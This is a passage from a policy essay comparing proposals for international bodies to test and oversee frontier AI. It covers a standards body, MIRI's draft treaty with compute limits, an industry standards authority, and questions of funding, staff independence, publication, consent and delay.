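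The body's staff would monitor countries' compliance without inspecting companies. For example, they could read American laws and executive orders to check whether the United States requires companies to report incidents. They would also use data from computing providers and information that leading developers agreed to share. The body would certify countries that met the standards and flag the others. Members could then refuse to buy AI services from flagged countries or to sell them what they need to build AI. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory. Trager thinks governments could build the body within months, and that China and the United States would probably join, particularly if their trading partners did.

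This partly answers the worry that an AI blacklist would have little effect because so much of the money behind the leading developers is American. Trager's proposal would apply pressure through the supply chain, where other countries have more power. But using that power is difficult. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes Dutch opposition to a proposed measure to curb China's access to chips. Persuading the Dutch to withhold machines from American customers would be harder still.

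The United States might also fail its first review because its pre-release testing is voluntary. Members would have to either flag the country with the leading developers or write standards lenient enough for it to pass. Reading a law does not show whether it works, which is why the Task Force rates effectiveness separately. Reviewers of AI laws would need to know whether a country's testers were competent, and could learn this from proficiency tests run by a technical secretariat.

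Canadian prime minister Mark Carney may have something similar in mind. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that he has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

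In 2023 three founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded. It argued that the problems were too varied, and relations between governments too difficult, for one agency. It predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different tasks.

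The existing bodies do overlap, but the idea of a single agency returned in the leaders' statement of September 2026. Supporters sometimes overstate how much backing it has. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 leaders endorsed creating an agency, but in the statement the leaders asked governments only to explore creating an institution.

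### A coalition led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for inspectors comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop that development, perhaps for decades. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance.

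The draft bans developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 leading 2025 AI chips (16 are worth about $500,000) in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

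These limits would soon become outdated. The researchers cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the technical body would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ within two years. The draft would also restrict research to slow these improvements, but the body would still need a quick way to change the limits.

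Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, so the early stages might look much like a modest testing secretariat. But they doubt that an international standards body could make superintelligence safe, because nobody knows how to do that. Their doubt is a fair warning about Trager's plan, but it applies less to testing, since staff can measure a dangerous ability without knowing how to remove it.

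### National regulators and an industry body

Governments could also leave the work to national bodies. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced a regulator that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds for which models would be covered. In the United States, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed mandatory outside testing, with legal power to block releases, according to Görgen.

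LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, along with the EU's members, to share technical facilities and jointly require companies to undergo testing and independent audits before entering their combined markets. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* similarly proposes a network of national institutes with no central control, like the internet.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports and certify outside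 auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies were still discussing whether it would test models itself, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

The companies used FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, as their model. But FINRA answers to a government agency, and firms generally need to join it to deal with the public. Stan reports that the developers had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, a company that dislikes a test can presumably leave.

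### Founding instrument and decision rule

The proposals differ most clearly in how they would begin, who would decide and how staff would get information.

| Proposal | Founding act | Who decides | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for the evaluation network | Agreement among its members | Core members, by vote | National institutes |
| Office for the AI summits | Agreement among summit governments | Summit governments | Technical meetings |
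| Standards body | Summit or ministerial declaration | Member governments | Laws, computing suppliers and developers |
| Agency on the nuclear model | Treaty | A board of governments, if it copies the IAEA | Inspectors |
| US–Chinese coalition | Treaty | An Executive Council that starts with two members | Inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers |
| Industry body | Agreement among three companies | The companies | Developers |

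A treaty can oblige governments to admit inspectors, but a few holdouts can keep it out of force for decades, as they have done with the nuclear test ban. The test-ban monitors began work under a simple resolution, and the Financial Action Task Force grew out of a paragraph in a G7 declaration. A similar resolution or declaration could work well for shared questions, report templates and comparisons between willing institutes. But a declaration gives nobody a legal right to test a company's model, so compulsory access would require national laws like the one Australia plans.

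A founding treaty does not guarantee that members will stay. UNESCO and the World Health Organization both have one, and the United States still chose to leave them. The opposite danger is a text that everyone signs because it demands little. In Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a former official who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics admits that 194 states adopted it but have applied it unevenly. Regular review probably matters more than legal form. The Task Force's recommendations, like UNESCO's, are not binding, but its reviewers return to each country and publish ratings.

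In a council of two, majority rule and unanimity are the same, since a majority of two is both members. The council could still let its technical body act at once unless a member vetoes the step. In the earlier example with three governments, Government 2 would accept testing up to level 4 but preferred no testing to anything stricter. If any government could cancel a staff decision and return testing to 0, the staff could safely choose level 4 but not 5, the same ceiling as under ordinary unanimity. But the staff would choose the level up to that ceiling, work would start without a meeting, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to object openly.

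Larger bodies could use the two-thirds voting rule of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for routine matters, such as next year's test programme. Governments with leading AI developers would probably not accept that rule for decisions to give the secretariat new powers. Founders might therefore have to allow a veto over new kinds of task in return for a standing mandate that lets staff continue existing ones.

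### Money and staff

Adan and colleagues suggest voluntary contributions at first, and perhaps later a formula based on factors such as the size of each economy. That formula would be risky for this network because the United States, by far the largest economy among the members, might owe nearly half the budget. If it paid 45% and left, the others would have to pay 82% more to keep the budget the same. Equal shares would reduce this risk, but Kenya would then owe as much as the United States. Capping the largest share would be a reasonable compromise. The measurement institutes' solution would also work well here, since each AI institute could pay for its own part in a comparison, leaving the central office little to pay for.

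Companies could also fund the secretariat. The industry body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed would depend on industry funding, Görgen writes. Such funding could create a conflict of interest, as when the World Bank sold advice to governments it was also ranking. A compulsory levy would be safer than a fee for each test, because a developer could not punish a bad result by taking its business elsewhere.

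Staff on loan from national institutes would bring recent experience and cost the central office little. But they would later return to employers who may hold an unwelcome finding against them, so a tester on a two-year loan might feel the same pressure as World Bank staff on short contracts. Chemical weapons inspectors are forbidden to take instructions from any government, and AI testers would need the same rule. The rule would work better if a permanent core staff on long contracts approved the results and nobody graded a model from their own country.

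An AI secretariat would have to borrow some of its staff. AI companies pay skilled researchers far more than most public bodies can, so the secretariat might struggle to hire enough of them. Some of the borrowed staff could come from developers, but the secretariat should keep them away from their employer's models and those of its competitors.

### Access and publication

AI testers need permission to examine a secret model, just as nuclear inspectors in Iran need permission for their inspections. The data that Trager proposes collecting from computing suppliers would help a little, because they could show that a company was training an unusually large model, but they could not show how good the model was at hacking.

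The proposal to make market access conditional on testing is more promising. A developer that wanted to sell in Europe, India and Japan would have a commercial reason to admit testers, whatever its own government thought of international bodies. But the American government could ask developers to refuse foreign testers, as it did in September. A company would then have to defy Washington or lose customers, and nobody knows which it would choose. Losing market access would also be a weak threat to a company that used its best models only for its own research.

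Before testing starts, governments should agree on who controls publication, because people will want to reopen the question when a result is bad. The developer could have a fixed time to correct factual errors in the report but no right to block it. The dispute over the OPCW's Douma investigation suggests that staff who disagree should be allowed to attach a dissent, and the World Bank's Doing Business ranking suggests that senior managers should not see scores until they are final.

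That last safeguard will not transfer completely, because some officials would have to see unfinished results to give a country's defenders early warning if a new model can break into power stations. Adan and colleagues also warn that companies may grant less access if they know results will be widely shared, and that governments may hold back findings that affect national security. If the secretariat delays publication while it warns defenders, it should set the new date in advance so that nobody can keep postponing it.

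### Consent and domination

Critics could object that a technical secretariat would govern people who never agreed to it. Staff who choose which dangers to test for also influence which dangers governments worry about. A country might care more about biased hiring software than about biological weapons, and expertise in computing doesn't give the staff the right to overrule it. An article in Perfil criticizes the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-hosted body with 46 member countries, for requiring new members to endorse principles they may not have helped write. Görgen similarly complains that the American companies' proposals would amount to a system of governance with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

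A secretariat could keep decisions about acceptable risk away from its staff. Adan and colleagues would leave these decisions outside the network because they depend on values more than evidence. But the choice of tests depends on values too, so the governing body could let every member, including those without an institute, vote on part of the test programme, while experts decide how to run each test. People could still object that they never voted for the experts, but their governments would have had some say in what the experts did.

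The members with models, money and testers might also control the secretariat, whatever its rules. Under the tiered plan, a country that could not afford an institute would never get a vote. Rival powers fear each other's influence too. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China uses international bodies to spread standards that favour its own companies. They want the United States to take part in shaping the rules, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect it of trying to favour American companies in the same way.

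Poor countries could share a regional institute and vote through it. The secretariat could invite companies to help with particular technical questions, as Adan and colleagues suggest, but exclude them from discussions about priorities. These rules would limit domination by powerful countries and companies but not end it. The United States could still leave, as could a developer that has not released its model, and knowing this could affect what the staff write in their reports.

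### Duplication, secrets and delay

National institutes have few skilled testers, and a new international laboratory would compete for them. It might also repeat tests that the British or American institute had done better. These objections are persuasive against a large laboratory, but much less so against an office that does only what a single institute cannot, such as setting proficiency tests for all of them. The international measurement bureau has stayed small by working largely in this way. Some repetition is also worth funding, because a second institute may catch the first one's mistakes.

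The objection about secrets is harder to answer because each new member adds another place from which an unreleased model or a hacking method could leak, and a leak can't be undone. If, for example, each member holding a secret had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two members and about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) with ten. Members could reduce the danger by keeping secret test questions to themselves and sharing only scores. There is no good answer yet for unreleased models, and the advice to leave access to them with individual institutes still seems sound.

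Perhaps the most uncomfortable objection is that a secretariat would give governments an excuse to wait. Leaders could announce a new body, fund it modestly, and answer every demand for rules by saying the experts were still measuring. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban worked for twenty years before governments adopted it, while AI developers may need only months to build something dangerous. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the leaders' September call, Aguirre (2026) welcomed talk of coordination but argued that the situation's urgency requires practical solutions.

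If a secretariat makes delay more comfortable for governments, it is a weak defence to say that they might well delay without one too, and would then have less evidence when they finally acted. A better defence is to tie results to decisions in advance. The institution in the leaders' statement would bring states together when a model crossed a threshold, which commits them only to a meeting. A national law could go further and require the regulator to restrict a model, or explain publicly why not, within 30 days of two accredited institutes reporting a specified ability. The secretariat's staff would still only measure, but ministers could no longer ignore a result without the public knowing.

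Governments will soon have chances to make such commitments. The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and that Andy Burnham is due to outline the plan in Florida later in December. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common safety agenda, including red lines for developers, to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.
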